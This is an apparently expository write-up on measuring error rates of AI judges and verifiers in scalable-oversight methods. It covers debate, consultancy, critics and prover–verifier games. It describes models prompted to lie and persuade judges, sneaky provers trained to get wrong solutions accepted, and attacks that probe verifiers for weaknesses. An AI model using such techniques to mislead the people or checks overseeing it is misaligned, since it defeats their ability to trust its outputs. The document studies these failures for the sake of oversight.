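Reliable labels and hundreds of cases are easiest to get for school mathematics, programming problems and reading comprehension. Scalable oversight, however, is meant for questions that have no answer key, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that protocols which do well in their benchmark may do so only where ground truth exists. The case for using checkable questions anyway is that a judge who fails on them is unlikely to do better where the evidence is less clear, though success on them is less informative than failure.

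One compromise is to use questions that are clear to the experimenter but hard for the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* does this by asking about a story that only the debaters can read in full. In 91% of its debates, the judge began between 45% and 55% confident in each answer. But hiding the text mostly tests whether debaters quote the right passage. Kenton and colleagues therefore added tasks in which the judge sees everything but is a weaker reasoner than the debaters.

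A correct answer key can still be the wrong standard if the aim is to reward sound arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a solution from pilot debates on mathematics problems graded by their final answer. The solution reached the right number but included an unproved claim that the critic did not challenge. A judge who accepts it counts as correct, so the data cannot show the false acceptance. The paper suggests grading the reasoning against a rubric instead.

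Filtering for clear answers also changes which questions the error rate describes. Requiring every careful reader to agree removes many of the ambiguous questions, and a judge's systematic errors may well be concentrated in those questions. An experimenter could keep the rejected questions as a separate stratum and measure swap consistency and agreement among judges on them, since neither measurement needs an answer key. If a two-option question has a right answer and a judge changes its verdict when the speakers swap places, one of the two verdicts must be wrong.

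## Splitting error rates by which answer is correct

When the correct answers are known, each verdict falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the answer being judged was correct and whether the judge accepted it. Accuracy combines correct acceptances with correct rejections, so it can't show whether the judge errs mainly on correct answers or on incorrect ones. Reporting the four cells separately shows this and needs no extra data.

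### The table of verdicts

Suppose a judge reads 200 proposed answers, half of them correct, and gives these verdicts:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 92 | 8 | 100 |
| Answer is wrong | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 122 | 78 | 200 |

Dividing each error count by its row total gives a false rejection rate of 8% (8 out of 100) and a false acceptance rate of 30% (30 out of 100). The same 30 false acceptances make up 15% of all verdicts and 79% of all errors, and papers sometimes report those figures under very similar names.

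Overall the judge is right 162 times out of 200, or 81%. That number depends on the even split between correct and wrong answers. If a share π of the answers is correct, accuracy is 0.92π + 0.70(1 - π), which changes with π even though the judge treats each kind of answer exactly as before:

| Share of answers that are correct | Accuracy | Accepted answers that are correct | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
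| One in five | 74.4% | 43% | 0.50 |
| Half | 81.0% | 75% | 0.64 |
| Four in five | 87.6% | 92% | 0.62 |

When only one answer in five is correct, most of the answers this judge accepts are wrong, so most of the rewards in training would go to wrong answers. When four in five are correct, the judge's accuracy is 87.6%, only 7.6 points higher than it would get by accepting every answer.

The last column gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the ordinary correlation between two yes/no variables, here whether the answer is correct and whether the judge accepts it. In the balanced set, the judge accepts a correct answer in 46% of all cases. If its verdicts had nothing to do with the truth, this would happen in 0.5 × 0.61 = 30.5% of cases. Dividing the difference by the two standard deviations gives

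$$\text{MCC} = \frac{0.46 - 0.5\times 0.61}{\sqrt{0.5\times 0.5\times 0.61\times 0.39}} = \frac{92\times 70 - 30\times 8}{\sqrt{122\times 78\times 100\times 100}} \approx 0.64$$

MCC separates a judge that tracks the truth from one that benefits from a favourable base rate, but it does not separate the two kinds of error. A suspicious judge that accepts 70 of the correct answers and 8 of the wrong ones also has an MCC of 0.64. MCC also depends on the base rate, as the table shows, so two judges' MCCs are comparable only if they judged similar mixtures of answers.

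### Sensitivity and criterion

A judge with a false acceptance rate of 30% may be unable to tell good answers from bad ones, or it may tell them apart but set a low bar for accepting. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes/no decisions, measures these two weaknesses separately.

Signal detection theory treats the judge as forming an impression of each answer, represented by a single number. Impressions of correct answers follow a bell curve, and impressions of wrong answers follow another with the same spread but a lower centre. The judge accepts an answer when its impression is above a fixed threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres, so a negative *c* means that the judge leans towards accepting.

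Let z(*p*) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area below it. Since the judge accepts 92% of correct answers, the centre of their curve lies z(0.92) = 1.405 standard deviations above the threshold. Since it accepts only 30% of wrong answers, the centre of theirs lies 0.524 below it. Therefore

$$d' = z(0.92) - z(0.30) = 1.405 + 0.524 \approx 1.93$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(0.92) + z(0.30)\right] = -\tfrac{1}{2}(1.405 - 0.524) \approx -0.44$$

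If this judge had the same sensitivity but a threshold at the midpoint, it would accept 83% of correct answers and 17% of wrong ones, for an accuracy of 83%. So its bias towards accepting lowers accuracy by only about two points on a balanced set. The other 17 points of error come from its limited ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. If 70% of the answers were correct, this bias would maximize accuracy.

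A poorly placed criterion and low sensitivity need different remedies. An experimenter may be able to move the criterion by changing the judge's instructions or requiring more confidence before it accepts an answer. Raising sensitivity takes a better judge or better information, which a second debater should provide.

Both numbers depend on the bell-curve assumption, which cannot be tested with a single pair of error rates. They also cannot be computed when a cell is empty, because z(1) is infinite, though a common fix is to add half a case to every cell. It is therefore best to report the raw rates and *J* alongside d′ and *c*. *J* is the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones, here 0.92 - 0.30 = 0.62, and it determined the direction of training in the equation of Rad and colleagues.

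People who judge whether someone is lying also lean towards believing the speaker. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis, which pooled 206 documents and about 24,000 judges, found that people without special aids or training correctly classified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. Those figures correspond to a d′ of about 0.2, which means the judges could barely tell truths from lies, and a *c* of about -0.18, which reflects their bias towards belief.

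### Recovering the base rate from the judge's verdicts

The judge in the example accepts 61% of the answers, although only 50% are correct. If a developer used the judge to estimate how often a model is right on new questions with no answer key, the estimate would be 11 points too high. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for medical screening tests that have known error rates. The acceptance rate *q* is a mixture of accepted correct answers and accepted wrong ones:

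$$q = \pi(1 - \text{FRR}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FAR}$$

where FRR is the false rejection rate and FAR the false acceptance rate. Solving for the base rate π gives

$$\pi = \frac{q - \text{FAR}}{1 - \text{FRR} - \text{FAR}} = \frac{0.61 - 0.30}{0.92 - 0.30} = 0.50$$

The denominator is *J*, so when *J* is near zero, the division magnifies every error in the inputs. Even in the example, where *J* is 0.62, if the developer measured each error rate on 100 answers, the 95% interval for π would run from about 42% to 58%, no matter how many new verdicts the judge gave.

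The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the new questions as on the old ones. When this is false, the formula sometimes gives an impossible result, such as a base rate of -8% if the judge accepted only 25% of the new answers. More often, the estimate is plausible but wrong. Even when the correction works, it estimates only how many answers are correct, not which ones, so it can't repair the rewards on individual answers.

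### Debates with nothing to accept or reject

In a symmetric debate, two copies of a model defend opposing answers and the judge picks one, so choosing the false answer also means rejecting the true one. A judge who is right 84% of the time therefore has false acceptance and false rejection rates of 16%, and a criterion of zero, regardless of any general tendency to accept or reject answers.

An experimenter could instead compare the error rate when answer A is true with the error rate when answer B is true. But if the letters were assigned by coin flip, a gap between the two rates can only mean that the judge prefers a letter or a position. That preference is worth knowing about, but showing the judge the same debate with the sides exchanged is a more direct way to find it. The gap does not show whether false answers win more often than true ones.

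Splitting error rates by which answer is correct is informative when the two classes differ in substance. They do when a judge accepts or rejects a proposed answer, or when a judge listens to honest consultants in some sessions and dishonest ones in others. The answer labels in a debate can also differ in substance. In the feature debates of Kovařík and Carey, the judge erred only when the true answer was "yes", so splitting errors by "yes" and "no" would reveal the problem.

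The split can miss errors that depend on the question. Judge 2 is always wrong on a fifth of the questions. If those questions were spread evenly over correct and wrong proposals, its false acceptance and false rejection rates would both be 20%. Its d′ would be 1.68 and its *c* zero, the same as for judge 1, which errs at random.

### Honest and dishonest consultants

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* split its consultancy results by whether the consultant was honest, revealing a difference that overall accuracy had hidden. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters, consultants and judges. The 413 sessions were 154 debates between people, 96 consultancies with human consultants, 87 debates between copies of GPT-4 and 76 consultancies with GPT-4. A person judged every session.

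Each question had one correct and one incorrect answer, and consultants had a 50% chance of having to defend the incorrect one. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the interface marked as genuine. Consultants got twice as much space so that judges could see the same amount of text per round in both protocols. Judges could ask questions, and after every round they gave a probability for each answer. They lost a small number of points for continuing.

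With human speakers, judges were right 84% of the time in debates and 74% in consultancies (p = 0.04). With GPT-4 speaking, the figures were 78% and 80%, too close to distinguish. On average, then, human and GPT-4 consultants look fairly similar. The split by honesty shows that judges made opposite mistakes with them:

| Consultant | Judge right when consultant is honest | Judge right when consultant lies | *J* | d′ | *c* |
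|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 88% | 60% | 0.48 | 1.4 | -0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 87% | 0.61 | 1.8 | +0.24 |

The 88% is calculated from the overall 74%, assuming half of the human consultants were honest. *J*, d′ and *c* are calculated from the two accuracy columns, counting agreement with the consultant as acceptance. Human liars fooled judges 40% of the time, while judges distrusted honest humans only about 12% of the time. With GPT-4, judges made more errors when the consultant was honest. The researchers suggest that judges often caught GPT-4 in a badly executed lie or got it to make good arguments for the other side, which settled the question. When GPT-4 was honest, they suggest, judges had nothing comparable to settle it and remained in doubt.

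The judges came from the same small pool in both conditions, so the criterion evidently depends on the speaker as well as the judge. The GPT-4 evidence is weak, though, because with about 38 sessions of each kind, the difference is roughly ten errors against five, which could easily be chance. The difference for human consultants, about 19 errors against six, is hard to explain by chance.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions from the same reading-comprehension dataset, but all their debaters and consultants were models. Each session had three rounds and a 900-word transcript limit, and a tool checked whether quotations appeared in the story. To make the speakers more persuasive, the researchers generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges were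 either models or people. The researchers recruited 30 human judges and kept 21 after a test phase, and those 21 gave 953 verdicts in the final experiment.

Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, and model judges 76% and 54%. Without any arguments, people got 60% and models 48%. Because the judge doesn't know whether a consultant is defending the correct answer, Khan and colleagues defined consultancy accuracy as the average of the two cases:

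$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-\text{FRR}) + (1-\text{FAR})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + J)$$

By the second equality, an accuracy of 54% means that *J* is 0.08, so the model judges accepted arguments for the correct answer only 8 percentage points more often than arguments for the incorrect one. Accuracy alone cannot show whether they accepted nearly every argument, almost none or about half. Khan and colleagues also plot the two cases separately, and they attribute the low accuracy to incorrect consultants misleading judges. They found that selecting for persuasive arguments helped incorrect consultants more than correct ones.

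### Why accuracy is a poor yardstick for consultancy

Kenton and colleagues noticed that a consultant who lies half the time makes a weak baseline, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues repeat the objection. A judge in a debate always hears the case for the true answer, but a judge in a consultancy hears it only half the time. Debate could therefore outperform consultancy without helping the judge weigh arguments any better.

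The split from the human consultancies lets us estimate how much this matters. A judge could hear a case for the true answer and a separate case for the false one, with no rebuttals, and pick whichever leaves the stronger impression. Under signal detection theory, the difference between the two impressions has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so this judge would be right with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve up to that point. For the human consultants d′ was about 1.4, which gives 84%, the same accuracy as the judges of the human debates.

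The match is partly luck, because the calculation relies on the bell-curve model and on fewer than 50 sessions of each kind. But the calculation does show that hearing both sides could account for debate's whole advantage in that experiment. That benefit is real for someone who needs the right answer, but there is no sign in these figures that the debaters' rebuttals made judges better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

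For this reason, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compare protocols by the gap between an agent's reward for honesty and its reward for lying, which they call the agent score difference:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_T - \log p_F$$

*p*<sub>T</sub> and *p*<sub>F</sub> are the probabilities the judge assigns to the true and false answers, each after a separate session in which the agent argued for that answer. In the paper's example, they are 0.8 and 0.6, so the difference between their natural logs is 0.29.

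That judge is only 50% accurate, no better than chance, because it favours the true answer in one session and the false answer in the other. Conversely, a judge that assigns the true answer a probability of 51% in both sessions is right every time, but the score difference is log 0.51 - log 0.49 ≈ 0.04, which gives almost no incentive to be honest.

In consultancy, accuracy doesn't determine the incentive, because 0.8 and 0.6 are beliefs formed in two different conversations and don't have to add up to 1. In a debate between identical debaters who speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side the agent takes. So *p*<sub>F</sub> is 1 - *p*<sub>T</sub>, and the score difference depends only on how much the judge believes the true answer. With *p*<sub>T</sub> = 0.8, it is log 0.8 - log 0.2 ≈ 1.39.

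For their experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, which use squared errors and can't become infinite. Their formula then simplifies to 2(*p*<sub>T</sub> - *p*<sub>F</sub>). This is twice *J*, with the judge's probabilities in place of its acceptance rates, so its highest possible value is 2. They tested three models as agents on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They tested two of the three both with and without a calculator.

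| What the judge sees | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.24 |
| One argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Consultancy rewarded honesty much less than a single argument with no conversation did. The researchers conclude that letting the judge ask questions gave the consultant more opportunities to manipulate it. The difference could also come from the instructions. They told the consultant that it didn't matter whether its arguments were correct and that its only goal was to convince the judge. For the single argument, they reused the debaters' prompt, which asked for the best possible case and a plausible reading of the question. A follow-up with identical prompts would distinguish between these explanations.

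The score difference also has limits. It assumes that current models, when told to argue for a false answer, behave roughly as a dishonest model would. Because it is an average over questions, it can be high even if lying is the better strategy on some of them, as it is with judge 2. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases too, since a very capable system may need only one such case.

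### Proposers and critics

Accepting and rejecting have a clear meaning in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, where a weaker model judges whether a proposer's solution is correct. A critic, which is a second copy of the proposer's model, may agree or disagree with the solution. Both speak for two rounds, without seeing each other's speech from the same round. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The judge sees the same proposed solutions in every condition, so any difference in its verdicts between conditions comes from what it reads about them.

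Of the five pairs of debater and judge, three worked on competitive programming problems, with hidden tests as ground truth. The other two worked on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which is the average of its F1 scores for correct and wrong solutions. The F1 score for a class combines the share of that class's solutions that the judge finds with the share of its labels for that class that are right. Averaging the two scores prevents a judge from scoring well just by accepting everything.

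Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points over consultancy for three pairs and made no detectable difference for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the paper reports that debate cut the judge's "false positive rate" by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while false negatives stayed roughly flat. But the paper's false positive and false negative percentages add up to the total error rate, so they are shares of all verdicts. The false acceptance rate is the false positive percentage divided by the share of proposed solutions that were wrong, which was between 26% and 40%. The table gives the false acceptance rates, with consultancy first and debate second.

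| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 61% → 33% | 5% → 5% | 0.35 → 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 49% → 22% | 1% → 0% | 0.50 → 0.78 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 70% → 47% | 4% → 1% | 0.26 → 0.52 |
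| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 42% → 42% | 7% → 5% | 0.52 → 0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | -0.2 points | 38% → 43% | 16% → 12% | 0.46 → 0.46 |

So debate lowered the false acceptance rate by 23 to 28 points where it helped, much more than the published 7 to 10. Even with a critic, Opus 4.5 still accepted almost half of the wrong solutions. The puzzle results come from only 45 and 47 wrong solutions, and the figures for the smallest judge are rougher than the rest because its consultancies covered a larger set of problems than its debates.

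The gain looks different when the baseline is a judge who reads the proposed solution and no arguments at all. In that condition, Opus 4.5 rejected 35% of correct solutions and accepted 40% of wrong ones. After the proposer had defended its solution, the judge rejected only 4% of the correct ones but accepted 70% of the wrong ones. *J* was 0.25 before the defence and 0.26 after it. Gemini 3 Flash changed in the same way, from 0.47 to 0.50. In other words, one-sided advocacy made these judges more trusting and hardly more discerning. (By contrast, d′ for Opus 4.5 doubles from 0.6 to 1.2 on the same figures, a good reason not to rely on it alone.)

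Opus 4.5's false acceptance rate rose from 40% when it read the solution alone to 47% with debate, an exception noted in the paper. Debate still helped because the judge stopped rejecting correct solutions. The paper's figures for Gemini 3 Flash don't quite agree. In a separate analysis, adding the critic's opening to the bare solution reduced acceptance of wrong solutions by 20.5 points, but the verdict counts imply a reduction of about 11.

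### When a critic helps

The paper attributes the difference between the pairs to a condition called a usable advantage, which has two parts. The critic must be better at classifying solutions than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims. In all five pairs the strong model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so this alone can't explain the difference. With gpt-oss, the critic was slightly worse than the judge working alone, and with the smallest Qwen judge it was only 0.7 points better. Where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's.

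To measure checking, the researchers had Claude Opus read the judges' reasoning and record whether each judge had done its own work, such as tracing the code or trying a new input. Among correct verdicts, the judges in the three successful pairs did so 78% to 100% of the time, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. For the smallest Qwen judge, the share fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. No human verified the labels, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

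One programming problem shows how a critic can change what the judge checks. The program had to construct a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a given sum. The proposer's code ruled out sums smaller than the number of nodes, *n*, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* - 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement and accepted the code. When the critic pointed out the higher minimum, the judge recalculated it, tried three nodes with a sum of 3, saw that the smallest possible sum was 5, and rejected the code.

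In the other problem, the code printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right output was 1. The critic named that exact input, but the gpt-oss judge wrote a table falsely stating that the code handled zero as a special case, and accepted the solution with 99% confidence.

The usable advantage condition is plausible, but five pairs can't establish it, and the paper describes it as a hypothesis. Both parts held in all three successful pairs and both failed in the other two, so the data can't show which part matters. Another experiment supports the part about the critic's advantage. When the researchers replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model, which was also the critic, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The judge's score with debate hardly changed, but its score with consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81.

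Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairs, judges who read only the solution and that message agreed with judges who read the whole debate 94% to 99% of the time. Adding a second consultant to defend a separate solution did not give the same benefit. It made no significant difference to the 35B Qwen judge and lowered the smallest judge's score by 5.6 points.

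The gain also depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt for the programming problems told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and do their own checks. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the 35B Qwen judge fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, again because consultancy improved. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal attribute this to scepticism, writing that the original prompt caused many more false rejections without a matching fall in false acceptances.

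The verdict counts suggest a different explanation. Under the original prompt, this judge rejected only 5% of correct solutions in consultancies and accepted 61% of wrong ones. Eliminating every false rejection would have raised its macro-F1 only from about 0.70 to 0.73. The simpler prompt raised the score to 0.77, so it must have reduced false acceptances. Two of the instructions that Elasky and colleagues removed told the judge to find a concrete failing input before rejecting a solution, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. Both favour acceptance, whatever the rest of the prompt does. However, the simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every condition, partly because that judge began to produce verdicts in the wrong format.

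Since the error rates depend so much on the protocol and the prompt, a Rogan–Gladen correction needs rates measured under the same conditions as the new verdicts. In consultancies, 62.5% of the solutions were correct, but Gemini 3 Flash accepted 80% of the solutions. Correcting the 80% with its error rates from consultancy gives 62.5%. Using its error rates from debate, where it accepted every correct solution and 22% of the wrong ones, would give 74%.

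## Measuring false acceptance in prover–verifier games

The false acceptance rates in the consultancy and critic experiments are for a judge facing one particular speaker. The verifier in a prover–verifier game should reject wrong answers no matter who argues for them, but no experimenter can test it against every possible prover.

### Completeness and soundness

The two goals come from the theory of interactive proofs, in which computer scientists study how a weak verifier can check claims from a powerful prover that it has no reason to trust. A verifier is complete if some prover can always get it to accept correct answers. It is sound if no prover can get it to accept a wrong one. Let FRR(*P*) and FAR(*P*) be the verifier's false rejection and false acceptance rates when prover *P* writes the proofs. Then

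$$\text{complete:}\ \min_P \text{FRR}(P) = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{sound:}\ \max_P \text{FAR}(P) = 0$$

These are the two error rates from the table of verdicts, except that the prover now varies. With real judges, researchers accept small error rates instead of requiring zero.

Soundness is much harder to test than completeness because it must hold for every prover, while one good prover is enough to demonstrate completeness. The false acceptance rate measured with one prover is only a lower bound on the worst rate, so a high rate can refute soundness but a low rate can't establish it. If a verifier accepts 2% of one prover's wrong proofs, some other prover might get all of its wrong proofs accepted.

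Suppose an experimenter tries 100 wrong proofs and the verifier rejects them all. If the true false acceptance rate for this prover is *f* and the tries are independent, this happens with probability (1 - *f*)<sup>100</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *f* at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 2.95\%$$

For *n* tries without a failure the bound is roughly 3/*n*, so getting it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tries.

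The bound of 3% applies only to the prover that wrote the 100 proofs, on questions like those 100. If the verifier accepts any proof that ends with a claim to have checked the arithmetic twice, the test will miss this weakness unless the tested prover writes such a claim. A prover trained on the verifier's verdicts would probably find it. A prover can also succeed through repeated attempts. If each has a 1% chance of acceptance, 300 independent attempts at the same question give a 95% chance that at least one wrong proof is accepted. The errors may also be concentrated on certain questions. A verifier that always accepts wrong proofs on 3% of questions, a milder version of judge 2, would still reject all 100 wrong proofs about 5% of the time.

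### Learning to check proofs

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned the theory into a way of training neural networks. The verifier answers a yes/no question and is rewarded for being right. The prover sends the verifier a message and is rewarded when the verifier answers "yes", whatever the truth. Their rewards therefore agree when the right answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no".

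The researchers want a verifier for which perfect recall is possible and perfect precision is guaranteed. Recall is the share of true claims that the verifier accepts, so perfect recall means a false rejection rate of zero. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, so perfect precision requires a false acceptance rate of zero.

The outcome depends on which network commits to its strategy first. If the prover does, the verifier can adapt to it and will never do worse than guessing, so the prover's best option is to send messages that carry no information. Anil and colleagues call this failure flooding the zone. If the verifier commits first, before anyone knows the question, the prover has to meet the verifier's standard to get a "yes". Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibria of this game are exactly the complete and sound protocols. Solving that version takes a lot of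 computation, so they trained the networks on the simultaneous game. It has the same good equilibria and some bad ones, including one in which the verifier ignores the prover.

Anil and colleagues therefore needed a test that could distinguish a good outcome from a bad one. Accuracy during training was not enough, because a verifier can score well by relying on some quirk of the prover's messages that happens to go with the right answer. They froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways. They kept training the prover against it, and they also used an optimiser to adjust the messages directly to make acceptance as likely as possible.

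They did this on two toy tasks. In the erasure task, the prover sees a single bit and chooses from 16 symbols, one of which it can send only when the bit is 1. In the other task, the verifier sees only part of a 10 by 10 grid of red and blue squares, and the prover has to point it to a plus sign of the right colour. For comparison, they trained some verifiers with a fully cooperative prover.

| Verifier's training partner | Task | Wrong claims accepted, retrained prover | Wrong claims accepted, optimised messages | True claims rejected |
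|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover that always argues "yes" | Erasure | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prover that always argues "yes" | Find the plus | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Cooperative prover | Both | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The false acceptance rates here come from columns that Anil and colleagues label "precision". The captions call the same quantity specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. Specificity fits the cooperative verifiers' scores of 0.0, since a verifier that accepts every true claim can't have a precision of zero.

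The cooperative verifiers show that a measured false acceptance rate can be far below the worst-case rate. Such a verifier may make few or no mistakes with the prover it trained with, but it accepted every false claim from a prover that wanted a "yes" whether or not the claim was true. The researchers add that their own verifiers might still accept some wrong proofs that are hard to find. This is least concerning in the erasure task, where anyone could try all 16 symbols.

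The study reports error rates but not agreement between verifiers, calibration or a breakdown by question type. Swap consistency doesn't apply because the game has only one speaker.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to GPT-4-family models solving grade-school mathematics problems. The prover writes a solution, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores it. The same model plays either a helpful or a sneaky prover, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover earns a reward for convincing correct solutions, and the sneaky prover for convincing wrong ones.

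Let *v*(*x*, *z*) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, for solution *z* to problem *x*. Let *h*(*x*) and *s*(*x*) be the helpful and sneaky solutions, let *c*(*x*, *z*) be 1 if the solution's answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let ℓ be a penalty that is zero only when the score matches the truth. In the theory, the verifier maximises

$$R_V = -\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(v(x,h(x)),\,c(x,h(x))\big)\big] - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(v(x,s(x)),\,c(x,s(x))\big)\big]$$

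The verifier's loss is an average over two provers, while soundness concerns the worst one. The two are connected because the sneaky prover is rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. If the verifier gave any wrong solution a score above zero, a sneaky prover that always played its best response would submit that solution or a higher-scoring one, and the verifier would incur a loss. A verifier with no loss against such a prover therefore accepts no wrong solutions. Kirchner and colleagues prove this for the case where the verifier commits first and the provers can produce any output.

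The sneaky prover in the experiments is a language model trained with a few thousand steps of reinforcement learning, so it finds only the wrong solutions that this training uncovers. Kirchner and colleagues also narrow the goal to soundness against provers of the same model class as the helpful one, since a developer knows which model it is asking for answers.

In each round, Kirchner and colleagues trained a new verifier on solutions from the base model and all the earlier provers, half correct and half wrong, and then trained a new prover against it. The verifier learned to score a correct solution higher than a wrong one to the same problem. This ranks solutions without setting a pass mark, so the verifier has no false acceptance rate. They instead measured how much training an attacker needed to fool the verifier.

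They ran three attacks with provers that had only the sneaky role or no role. Two counted as successful once 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and their average score matched that of the helpful prover's correct solutions. The third rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score and counted as successful when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size. Verifiers a thousandth of its size remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4. The researchers acknowledge that there is no simple way to check a verifier against every sneaky prover in the model family.

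Their verifiers could also do well by recognising which prover wrote a solution, because helpful solutions are mostly correct and sneaky ones mostly wrong. To see how easy this was, the researchers trained a very small classifier to tell the two apart. By the end of the initial round it did so almost perfectly, but in the last round it did no better than chance. A verifier from an early round might therefore have a low false acceptance rate on the provers it was trained against even if it is poor at mathematics.

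The sneaky solutions that earned high scores late in training vary a lot in quality. One calculates the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. It divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three. This error is easy to miss. Another calculates how much firewood someone burns from the start of November to the end of February, but counts 11 days in November.

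### The human raters

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. They randomly assigned solutions to 75 raters, who had 45 seconds to judge each one without a calculator or scratch paper. They excluded four raters who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements. Each rater saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each stage of training.

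When the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and then largely unintelligible, and raters judged them more slowly and less accurately. When training included the verifier, raters' accuracy rose from round to round. By the end, they judged the trained prover's solutions about as accurately as the untrained prover's, and the trained prover solved far more problems.

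The study gives these accuracies only as points on graphs and doesn't split the errors into false acceptances and false rejections. Half of the solutions were wrong, so the rise in accuracy means a higher *J*, but it doesn't show whether the raters accepted fewer wrong solutions, rejected fewer correct ones, or both.

Even with the split, the false acceptance rate would describe how often raters accept honest mistakes, because all the solutions came from provers meant to give correct answers. The researchers also dropped every problem on which the prover's 128 attempts were all correct or all wrong, about a third of the problems in each round. They told raters to judge the whole solution, but the answer key apparently depended only on the final number, so rejecting a right answer for bad reasoning would count as a false rejection.

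People judged sneaky solutions only in an earlier pilot with 10 raters and a one-minute limit. Raters were right about most of them, but less often as the rounds went on. Nearly all of these solutions were wrong, so the fall in accuracy roughly means a rise in false acceptance. But the raters saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because learning or fatigue could have affected the results. Fatigue could explain the whole decline, and learning would make a real decline look smaller.

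The study includes only one of the other diagnostics, a breakdown by difficulty, for the provers trained on correctness alone. Raters' accuracy fell most on problems that the model itself could not reliably solve. The study measures neither calibration nor agreement between raters.

### Separating solving from explaining

Making solutions checkable lowered the prover's accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover solved 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correctness.

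Kim and Lee trace this to the definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues' definition requires the helpful prover to solve every problem and the verifier to accept every solution. A prover that gets a third of its answers wrong fails this requirement even if the verifier never rejects a correct answer. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the prover's correct answers, which means a false rejection rate of zero.

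In their decoupled game, Kim and Lee first train a solver to get the right answer and then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's work in a form that the verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which gets the correct answer in its prompt, writes convincing arguments for wrong ones. The solver and translators used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and the verifier used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone was right on 57.0% and the solver with the translator on 56.9%. In Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game, the prover was right on 22.3%. They changed several details of that game, and they suggest that its prover may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

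These are accuracies of the prover. Kim and Lee don't report either of the verifier's error rates, or any of the other diagnostics, and they ran no tests with people. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to succeed in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become more robust. Kim and Lee could have tested this directly, because the solver was wrong on about 440 of the test problems and the faithful translator defended nearly all of those wrong answers. If the verifier had rejected every one, the 95% upper bound on false acceptance for this translator would have been about 0.7%.

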